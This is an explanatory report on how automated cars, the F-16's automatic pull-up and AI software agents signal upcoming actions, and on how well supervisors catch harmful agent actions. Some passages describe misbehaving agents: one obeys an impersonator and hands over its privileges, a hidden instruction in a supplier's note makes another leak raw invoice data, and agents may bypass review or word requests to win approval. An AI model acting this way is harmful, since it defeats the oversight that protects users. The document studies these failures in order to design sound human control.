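In the road-crossing experiment in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), people found the situation harder to understand and hesitated more when they met an automated car without a display than when they met a human-driven car. A display improved their awareness and their decisions. They found the car's intention even easier to understand after someone had explained the display to them, but a city can't explain it to every pedestrian.

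*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that pedestrians are more willing to cross when a car signals that it will yield. This is a benefit only if the car does stop. The review also notes that people still rely on the car's movement when deciding whether to cross. This gives them some protection from a false signal, because a pedestrian who watches the car's speed can see that it isn't slowing down.

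After months of correct displays, people may stop checking what the car is doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a display is wrong once in 10,000 crossings, and that a pedestrian who also watches the car notices nine out of ten wrong displays. That person steps in front of a moving car once in 100,000 crossings. If they rely on the display alone, the risk is ten times higher, even though the display is as reliable as before. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns of this overtrust and cites a proposal to teach pedestrians to spot malfunctions.

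A pedestrian can also rely too much on a correct signal. A car in the nearest lane may really be stopping, but its display doesn't indicate whether a car in the next lane will stop. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that a projected crossing could cover both lanes to show where the signal applies, which would work only if the cars coordinated with each other.

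Some researchers recommend that cars signal only when it is safe to cross, because pedestrians may misread a message that the car will not yield. A car showing no signal could then be one that won't stop, one with a broken display or one that never had a display. Pedestrians should treat all three as unsafe, so the ambiguity does little harm here. It would do more harm in a veto window, where an action proceeds unless someone objects, because people who see no warning won't know to object.

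A designer could make the display more accurate by switching it on only once the car has started braking, but the pedestrian would then learn of the car's intention a little later. A software agent's interface creates a similar risk of overtrust if it puts a green "checked" badge beside each request, because after a few hundred correct badges a supervisor may look only at the colour.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

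Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too much on something else. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, in late 2014 to prevent these crashes.

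Earlier collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot to pull up. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that these systems were prone to false alarms, that pilots could misinterpret the warnings or make the wrong manoeuvre, and that an unconscious pilot couldn't respond.

Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the autopilot rolls it upright and pulls up hard until it is clear. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*.

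The warning consists of two chevrons, or arrowheads, on the transparent display in front of the pilot. They appear at the left and right edges when the system detects a possible collision and move towards each other as the danger grows. They meet 1.5 seconds before it would be too late for a pull-up to save the aircraft, and the automatic pull-up then begins. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, describes this sequence but doesn't give the length of the warning, which is the time between the chevrons' appearance and their meeting.

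The chevrons show what will happen, and the gap between them shows how soon. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up first. If the pilot does nothing, the system acts, as in a veto window, but here doing nothing leads to the safer outcome. A mistaken pull-up is also usually brief, and the system then returns control. The Patriot's automatic mode also acted unless someone stopped it, but its mistakes killed people. A software equivalent would be an agent that pauses when it detects an unexpected bulk deletion and nobody responds.

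*In the Seat With AGCAS*, by former F-16 pilot Jaros (2016), describes a dive in which a warning wasn't enough. A student blacked out at 17,000 feet and went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed "2 recover!" at 12,320 feet and again about two seconds later. He was making a third call when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulled the aircraft up at 8,760 feet. The instructor knew what had to happen, but he could only radio the student, who was unconscious. The student later told the U.S. Air Force that he woke up to the word "recover" and began to pull up, but by then Auto-GCAS had already acted.

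### Keeping false alarms rare

The developers of Auto-GCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, ranked three aims for it: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and they would if it kept interrupting them.

To find out when an automatic pull-up would feel unnecessary, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. In these tests, a pull-up stopped being a nuisance about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it would work. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the "nuisance budget". Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system doesn't act sooner than they would.

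In flight tests, Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, used the time left to react as the measure of when a warning was a nuisance. Earlier designs had used height above the ground, but an aircraft descending at 270 metres a second loses about 400 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 metres a second loses 30. A fixed height would therefore be too low for the first or far too high for the second. The first test runs left at least 4 seconds to react, and later runs reduced this in steps to 1.5, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable.

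Jaros quotes a pilot from a test squadron who recalled three unnecessary pull-ups in 1,000 flying hours. He also mentioned complaints about the system during strafing runs, in which pilots dive at a target, but he thought it interfered only if they flew the attack badly. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the chevrons rarely precede an unnecessary pull-up, so pilots have little reason to ignore them.

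Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, and the total may have risen since the pages were published. The US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

These figures measure the automatic pull-up and provide almost no evidence about the warning, because a pilot who saw the chevrons and recovered in time wouldn't appear in the count. The evidence for the chevrons comes from interviews with 15 test pilots, who said the chevrons helped them anticipate what the system would do. Many of these pilots had also worked on developing the system, so they may have been inclined to like it.

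The pilots disagreed about whether to show the chevrons by default. Some worried that other pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Three of the 15 thought the system as a whole would change how pilots fly, and one said he had flown lower and more comfortably with it. Koltai and colleagues proposed comparing pilots' altitudes with and without chevrons in a simulator experiment. People supervising a software agent might take similar risks, for example by giving it access to more accounts because they expect a warning before anything goes wrong.

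### Choosing signals that improve decisions

The best evidence that these displays help people make correct decisions comes from comparing the headset with the monitor. Both showed the same planned path, but the headset placed it among the real objects, which made people faster and more accurate. Familiar icons helped people understand Cozmo's suggestions, though they didn't clearly lead to better results in the maze. Animation raised trust and satisfaction without a comparable gain in understanding.

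It is probably better for a software agent to show a proposed change inside the document or account it will affect, in words the supervisor already uses. A moving avatar or friendly face might only make people feel better about the agent.

Tests of such a display need to include actions that the supervisor should stop. If every action in the test is correct, a display that only makes people more likely to approve will seem to improve their decisions. Tests of pedestrian displays have the same problem if the car always stops when its display signals that it will.

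## How software agents announce their actions and how people stop them

People can see a robot arm start to cross the table before it knocks over a cup, but a software agent can delete a folder with no visible build-up, so its designers have to add any advance signal. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues list twelve problems in communication between people and agents. One is the question "What is the agent about to do?" Users who know the answer can correct a misunderstanding before the agent does something irreversible.

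Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, looked at how 22 publicly available agents communicate with their users. They found six design patterns, four of which bear directly on intervention: visible plans and actions, controls for interrupting the agent or taking over, a "watch mode" that requires direct supervision on sensitive sites, and rules that users set for when the agent must ask. The other two are memory that users can edit and a display showing that the agent is working in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what it can affect. Because the study catalogues features, it can't show how well they work.

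### Plans, requests, previews, live views and delays

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, can operate a web browser, run code and edit files. It first shows the user a plan, which the user can edit, and starts work only when the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept" (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). For example, if asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, it might plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger can change the site before the search begins.

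The plan is a list of steps in ordinary language. A plan written as a computer program could be more flexible, but users would find it harder to understand. But one approved sentence in ordinary language can cover many actions. "Buy the charger" doesn't specify a price or a delivery address, so users who review a plan are more likely to catch a wrong approach than a wrong detail.

Open WebUI's documentation describes a plan mode that removes the agent's tools for changing files. The agent can read and research, but it can't start the work until the user approves the plan. Unlike the instruction Summer Yue gave OpenClaw, this approval gate doesn't depend on the agent retaining an instruction.

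Google's coding agent Jules also shows a plan and asks for approval. But Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan automatically, so there is "no need to babysit". A user who leaves must therefore object before the timer runs out, but the guide doesn't say how long that is. The risk is limited because Jules works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine. A bad plan mostly wastes time, provided that somebody checks the result before using it. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a second AI agent that reviews plans no person has to approve.

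Since a plan can't anticipate everything, an agent may also need to ask the user just before a particular action. Before an action runs, Magentic-UI's "action guard" classifies it as always, maybe or never irreversible. The "maybe" category is needed because the same kind of action can have very different effects. For example, clicking "continue" might turn a page or place an order.

*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard messages for agents to send to people. An agent that sends a permission request must wait for approval, whereas one that sends a notification can carry on. In the paper's simulated example, an agent repairs a faulty service and then asks an engineer for permission to restart it. The engineer sees the changes beside a red approval button.

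*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) adds previews to agents that people normally control through a text terminal. Its code review screen shows the proposed command, an explanation, the affected files and a diff marking added and removed lines. The user can approve some changes and send others back. For email, it shows an editable draft and waits for confirmation before the agent sends it. In one demonstration, a user corrected a draft on a phone and the agent sent it from a distant server. The evaluation consists of three such demonstrations, with no controlled comparison of how many mistakes people catch.

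A live view lets the user watch the agent work. Magentic-UI displays the agent's browser and animates its actions, giving a short preview of each one. Users can pause the agent or take over the browser at any time, but they have to react before a click takes effect. Watch mode in OpenAI's Operator requires the user to supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email and banking. Feng and colleagues warn that a person can have the right page open and still not pay attention.

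Some products also have a configurable delay, but it may come too late to stop the action. In the coding assistant that SourceCraft documents, the delay for automatically approved edits starts after the assistant has changed the file. The delay gives error-checking software time to find problems before the assistant continues, which can prevent further mistakes, but people can't use it to stop the original edit.

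| Form | Example | If nobody responds | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that needs approval | Magentic-UI | Work doesn't start | Stays open until someone answers |
| Plan with a timer | Jules | Work starts | Lasts as long as the timer |
| Permission request | A2H | The action waits | Stays open until someone answers |
| Preview held for approval | AgentClick | The email remains a draft | Stays open until someone answers |
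| Live view | Magentic-UI | The action goes ahead | Only the short preview |
| Notification | A2H | The action goes ahead | None guaranteed |
| Delay after an edit | SourceCraft | The assistant continues | None for that edit |

Only the forms that hold the action give the supervisor a dependable response window.

### What a usable notice contains

A supervisor needs to know exactly what an action will do, what and how much it will affect, whether anyone can undo it, when it will happen and how to stop it. The A2H message format has fields for the type of message, a one-line summary, the details and the buttons. It has no separate fields for scale, timing or reversibility, so this information appears only if the agent includes it in the details. If the format required these fields, software could reject an incomplete notice before a person saw it.

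Suppose an online shop asks its agent to delete the test accounts its developers created for a trial in the spring. The agent finds that test accounts have no orders, so it prepares to delete every customer without an order. It posts this notice:

"Cleaning up leftover test accounts in the customer database."

The supervisor recognises the request and sees no reason to object. A usable notice would contain the following, again with invented figures:

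| Information | Content of the notice |
|---|---|
| Difference from the request | 4,655 of the records to be deleted are not marked as test accounts |
| Original request | "Delete the test accounts from the spring trial" |
| Action and target | Delete customers with no orders from the live customer database |
| Scale | 4,812 of 61,340 records |
| Other effects | Sends an "account closed" email to every address |
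| Undo | Staff can restore the records for 30 days but can't recall the emails |
| Timing | Starts at 14:30, in 20 minutes, unless someone cancels it |
| How to stop it | "Cancel deletion" button, which works even if the agent doesn't respond |

The first row shows that something is wrong, and a supervisor in a hurry may not read past it. The row about emails matters because the agent never decided to send any, but the shop's database sends them automatically whenever an account closes.

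Choosing how much detail to show is another of Bansal and colleagues' twelve problems. Hardly anyone would read a list of all 4,812 names. A random sample of ten would almost certainly reveal this mistake, since about 97 per cent of the records belong to real customers. But if only 50 of the records belonged to real customers, the sample would include at least one of them only about 10 per cent of the time. The notice should therefore give a count for each type of account, with the full list one click away.

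### Tying the notice to the command

The vague notice described what the agent was trying to do, and the agent may not have meant to mislead. But nothing ensured that the notice matched the delete command. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that visible reasoning helps users only if it reflects the process that actually produces the agent's actions. They also warn that an agent might word its requests in ways that nudge people towards approval.

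For the customer records, software outside the language model could build the notice from the pending command like this:

1. The software intercepts the delete command and holds it. The agent has no other way to change the database.
2. It searches for the records that match the command, without deleting them, and saves the list.
3. It fills in the notice from the list, the command and the database's settings, including the setting that sends the emails.
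4. It calculates a fingerprint of the command, the list and those settings. This is a short code that changes if any of them changes, and the software stores it with the notice.
5. Just before the deletion, it calculates the fingerprint again from what is about to run. If the two differ, it blocks the deletion and issues a new notice.

The system has to save the list because the database can change while the supervisor is deciding. Someone who opens an account at 14:20 has no orders yet, so if the system ran the agent's original command at 14:30, it would delete a customer who wasn't in the notice. The system should delete only the records on the saved list, after checking that none of those customers has since placed an order. Security engineers call this gap between checking data and acting on it "time of check to time of use".

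The documentation for Plannotator, a tool for reviewing coding agents' plans, similarly tells users that if a plan changes after approval, they should treat it as a new proposal, review the differences and decide again. An approval for a command should also work only once, or the agent could reuse it the next day on different records.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the review software. AgentClick connects to an agent through written instructions for submitting proposals. This makes it easy to add to existing agents, but an agent that doesn't follow the instructions might act without submitting anything. Keeping the database password in the review software, where the agent can't read it, would prevent this.

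An exact command such as "Run cleanup.sh" can name a script without showing what it will do. The system could run the script on a copy of the data, with outside connections switched off, and show what changed. If it can't predict the effect, it should report this in the notice and wait for approval before acting.

The agent's explanation is still useful because the command doesn't show why the agent chose it. The interface can label the explanation as the agent's and put it next to the facts the software has calculated. The supervisor would then notice the mismatch between "test accounts" and 4,655 records that aren't marked as test accounts.

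### Controls outside the agent's reasoning

Agents need to be interruptible, which means that the people overseeing them can pause, redirect or stop them and, where possible, reverse their actions, without the agents being able to interfere. A "stop" message in the chat doesn't make an agent interruptible if the language model's output determines how the agent responds.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains why a more dependable stop is possible. A language model can only produce a request to send an email, and a separate program with access to the account has to send it. Because that program is ordinary software, people can stop it by revoking its access or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes next.

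The program, the model and the services they use often run on computers belonging to different companies. As a result, stopping one part can leave others running:

| What someone stops | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued | The model's provider |
| Access to one tool | The program may try again or use another tool | The company using the agent |
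| The server running the program | The program may start again elsewhere | That company or a cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | The program and the requests it has already sent | The model's provider |

Perez's list of places to intervene also includes the processors and the power supply. Cutting the power may destroy records that investigators need, and it won't recall an email the agent has already sent.

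Suppose the supervisor in the shop notices the deletion at 14:31, after it has started. Stopping the model wouldn't stop the deletion because the database already has the command. The "Cancel deletion" button should cancel the command in the database, block the agent's access so that it can't try again, and hold any unsent emails. One button should do all three so that the supervisor doesn't have to find separate controls while customers' accounts are being deleted.

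People also have to know that the control exists. Perez describes an accident in February 2026, when an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents aren't enough to show that the campaign made the difference, but practising with an agent's stop button before an emergency takes little effort.

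Anyone can stop an escalator by pressing a button, but giving everyone full control of an agent is dangerous. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. One solution would be to let any member of staff pause the agent but require proof of identity to restart it, delete its files or change who controls it.

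### Pausing, ending and half-finished work

Feng and colleagues note that an interruption can take effect immediately or after the current step, and that the system may also need to reverse recent actions. The best choice depends on what the agent is doing. Suddenly cutting power to a chemical plant can make it more dangerous, so operators shut it down in a planned order. Similarly, stopping an agent between two related changes can leave things worse than making both changes or neither.

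Suppose an agent is paying 200 employees and someone stops it after 60 payments. If the agent restarts from the beginning, it may pay those 60 people twice. The payment system needs its own record of completed payments so that the agent can continue with the 61st. The system should keep this record where the agent can't change or delete it.

What cancelling a deletion can undo also depends on how the database carries it out. If the database deletes all the records in one transaction, cancelling before the end restores every record, but if it deletes them in separate batches, the finished batches stay deleted. The notice should therefore explain what cancelling will do once the work has begun.

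A pause keeps the agent's place in the task so that the supervisor can investigate and then let it continue. A mistaken stop therefore causes little disruption, and people may intervene sooner if they don't have to be sure that something is wrong. Magentic-UI lets users pause the agent, adjust the remaining steps or work in the browser themselves, and then resume. It also reminds users who take control to tell the agent what they changed. Otherwise, the agent could resume with outdated information about the page and repeat or undo their work.

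If an attacker has taken over the agent, or the agent keeps returning to a harmful plan, the supervisor needs to do more than pause it. They need to end the run, revoke the agent's access and cancel its scheduled tasks. After the supervisor pauses or ends a run, the interface should list what the agent finished, what it left incomplete and what is still waiting to run.

### What the law requires

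Few laws require a way to stop an AI system. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven include a binding requirement to stop something. Most of those seven are about stopping a service or its use, such as an order to suspend a chatbot that breaks content rules, and only three provide for stopping a system while it is running.

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a supervisor can halt them in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A company using such a system must suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit decisions, so an agent that tidies an inbox would usually fall outside these duties. The Act also doesn't define a safe state, which is hard to identify when an agent is stopped after paying 60 of 200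 employees.

In South Korea, the head of a central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop their models and cut off access to them. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The House bill, introduced in July 2026, has not become law.

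None of the forty documents provides for stopping an agent in several places at once, although a complete stop may require that. Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm from the AI Incident Database. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases, nothing had stopped the AI system. This figure probably overstates how often stopping fails, because prevented harms are less likely to reach the database. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, whereas in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, mostly no one had clear authority to use the means available.

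These laws mainly concern serious dangers and systems that break the rules, so they wouldn't give the shop's supervisor 20 minutes to cancel a deletion. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect when the action's possible harm justifies it, except where waiting would itself be dangerous. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, a database could keep deleted records recoverable, and an email system could wait before sending a message.

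### What delay, staging and undo can rescue

Staging a job, or doing it in parts, gives the supervisor more time to stop it before it is finished. If the shop deletes its 4,812 records in batches of 100, one batch a minute, the job takes about 48 minutes. A supervisor who notices the mistake after 10 minutes can still save more than three-quarters of the records.

The shop could also make mistakes easier to reverse by first hiding the accounts, without deleting anything or sending any emails. If nobody found a mistake within 30 days, it could issue a new notice and then delete the records permanently. Customers who tried to log in during those 30 days would expose errors that the supervisor had missed, though some would be annoyed at having to report them.

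Undo gives people another chance after an action has taken effect. In the earlier veto window example, a wrong action caused $10,000 of harm, and the best window of 23 minutes gave an expected cost of $66.50 per action. Suppose the company can now restore deleted records for $300, and somebody notices nine out of ten wrong deletions before the recovery period ends. The average harm from a wrong deletion is then

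0.9 × $300 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,270

With a 1 per cent chance of error, the expected harm is $12.70 per deletion, even without a veto window. The formula now gives a best window of about 2.4 minutes, which would save only another 15 cents. The company might as well start deleting immediately and work on ensuring that people notice mistakes and can reverse them. This calculation leaves out the cost of keeping backups and any harm that restoring the records doesn't repair, such as the emails.

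Undo may not cover everything an agent can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can return files to an earlier state, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that this reverses only direct edits, not changes the agent makes through shell commands. According to Anthropic, the version for developers who build their own agents backs up a file before the agent's editing tools change it. That version has much the same limit, and it also doesn't track edits by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts. The same change to the same file may therefore be reversible or permanent, depending on how the agent makes it. An "undo available" label should apply to the particular command about to run.

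An undo feature can't reliably reverse a payment. A bank can cancel a transfer it is still holding, but once the money has arrived, getting it back may depend on the recipient. Trades are also hard to reverse. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Buying them back would be slow and costly, and the price may have changed. A spending limit and required approval for large trades would help more than a stop button pressed after the sale.

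Publication is also hard to reverse. A company can delete a false announcement, but people may already have copied it or acted on it. Publishing to a small group first would mean fewer people see a mistake, although any of them could pass it on.

Disclosure of private information can be even harder to undo. If an agent sends a password to the wrong person, the owner can change it. But if the agent sends a patient's medical history to an employer, nobody can make the employer forget it, so any response window has to come before the agent sends the message.

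## How often people catch a harmful action that was announced

A response window gives a supervisor time to stop a harmful action, but that doesn't help if the supervisor looks at the announcement and lets the action go ahead. In the largest experiment on this, people let the harmful action go ahead more than six times out of seven.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code used to ask its users for approval before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default, in which a language model reviews each action in the user's place and blocks the ones it considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared auto mode with user approval.

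A research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one of the usual permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

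Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers follow from the totals. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

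The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Habituation could explain the testers' decline. But people who click through prompts quickly also see more of them, so the later group may have included more careless testers. Habituation can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

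The test setting may explain some of the harmful commands that people let through. Testers have little to lose if a command destroys files that belong to the study, and they may assume that a strange command is part of the set-up. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, so the rate for developers working on their own projects could be higher or lower than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how well auto mode performed, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 harmful ones.

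The experiment tested an approval gate, so it provides no direct evidence about veto windows. But someone who clicks "approve" without reading would probably also let a veto window expire.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

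### Why people reject plans more often than commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3 per cent of Claude Code's requests to perform a single action and 39 per cent of its plans. This difference does not show that people read the plans and ignore the single actions, because a rejection is not the same as a caught mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of single actions and half of all plans need changing. People who rejected 3 per cent of the actions and 39 per cent of the plans would then be rejecting some actions that were fine and approving some plans that needed changing.

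Plans probably do need changing more often. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described planning as a negotiation in which they asked the agent questions such as "why do you think we need two classes?" and sent the plan back until it suited them. Many of the rejections in Anthropic's data may be part of this ordinary drafting.

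A plan also gives the reader more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and previews of changes contain the most information, whereas most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a command that only names a script reveals almost nothing about its effects. That paper analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 31, the user had approved an uninformative prompt, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

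There are other possible reasons. People see far fewer plans than commands, so they have less chance to get used to plans. They also see a plan before the work begins, when they are still thinking about the task and can reject the plan without wasting any work. An experiment could separate these explanations by putting the same mistake in a plan for some people and in a command for others.

According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some time turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, either entirely or for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. If prompts annoy people enough that they turn them off, the prompts protect them less than the catch rate suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or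 pressure to keep moving.

### How experienced users supervise

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives figures from a study of Claude Code use that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The share of work steps that people interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5 to about 9 per cent.

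Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking each action and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may come from removing the approval step itself, because users then have to interrupt actions they would otherwise have refused in advance.

Few of the interruptions seem to have been about danger. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Half of all work steps finished within about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away could easily miss the chance to interrupt.

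The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched their agents work. They mostly gave the agents small jobs that finished quickly, and looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. When they found a problem, redirecting the agent often didn't work. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Once the agent had finished, several developers treated its plan as a reliable account of what it had done. That saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that the agent followed the plan, which is one of the things a reviewer is supposed to check. One developer building software for a larger system instead read and approved every line.

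### Notices that explain the consequence

People catch more harmful actions when a notice gives them what they need to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the raw rows.

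In their experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The table includes d′, which measures how well people distinguish two cases and is calculated here from the two refusal rates. Rosen and colleagues used the same measure for the robot arm.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time |
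|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds |

The rise in d′ shows that people were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and weren't just refusing more of everything. But they took about twice as long as with the short description. In the invoice example, the last interface quoted the user's restriction and stated that the attachment had been built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

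Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be chance, since Hossain and colleagues' estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and also 7 of 30 with the stated consequence.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough because the requests were different. Reviewing was the volunteers' only job, and half the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and saw one dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones, which is more like real supervision.

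Wrong actions were also common in Yan's (2026) experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group had to approve each action individually, another relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

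The group with rules blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions. Individual approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more and automated review 14.5 points more, so people did at least as well as automated review. This differs greatly from Anthropic's result, and the frequency of wrong actions may again be part of the reason. Participants also saw only 18 requests, which gave them little time to become habituated.

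The rules helped less than expected because people chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases. This postponed the decision until the agent made its request, and then they often said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

### Feeling sure after checking

A reviewer who takes more time may still miss the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

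In the first study, participants supervised three jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, which was the most common problem. Only three of the six noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

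In the second study, researchers summarised finished jobs in three ways and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text that cited its evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

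The third study compared the ordinary record of the agent's work with a new version that linked the checklist to the evidence. Participants who correctly recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new version and 271 seconds with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose only from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9 to 77.1 per cent).

The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. The two extra correct judgements came from participants accepting every correct answer with the new version, whereas they had rejected two with the old one. Their average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. These effects are uncertain with so few people, but the checklist is a likely reason for the false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly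 recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who used a coding agent to write short Python programs. Some programs contained a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, and after 34 of the 43 failures they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

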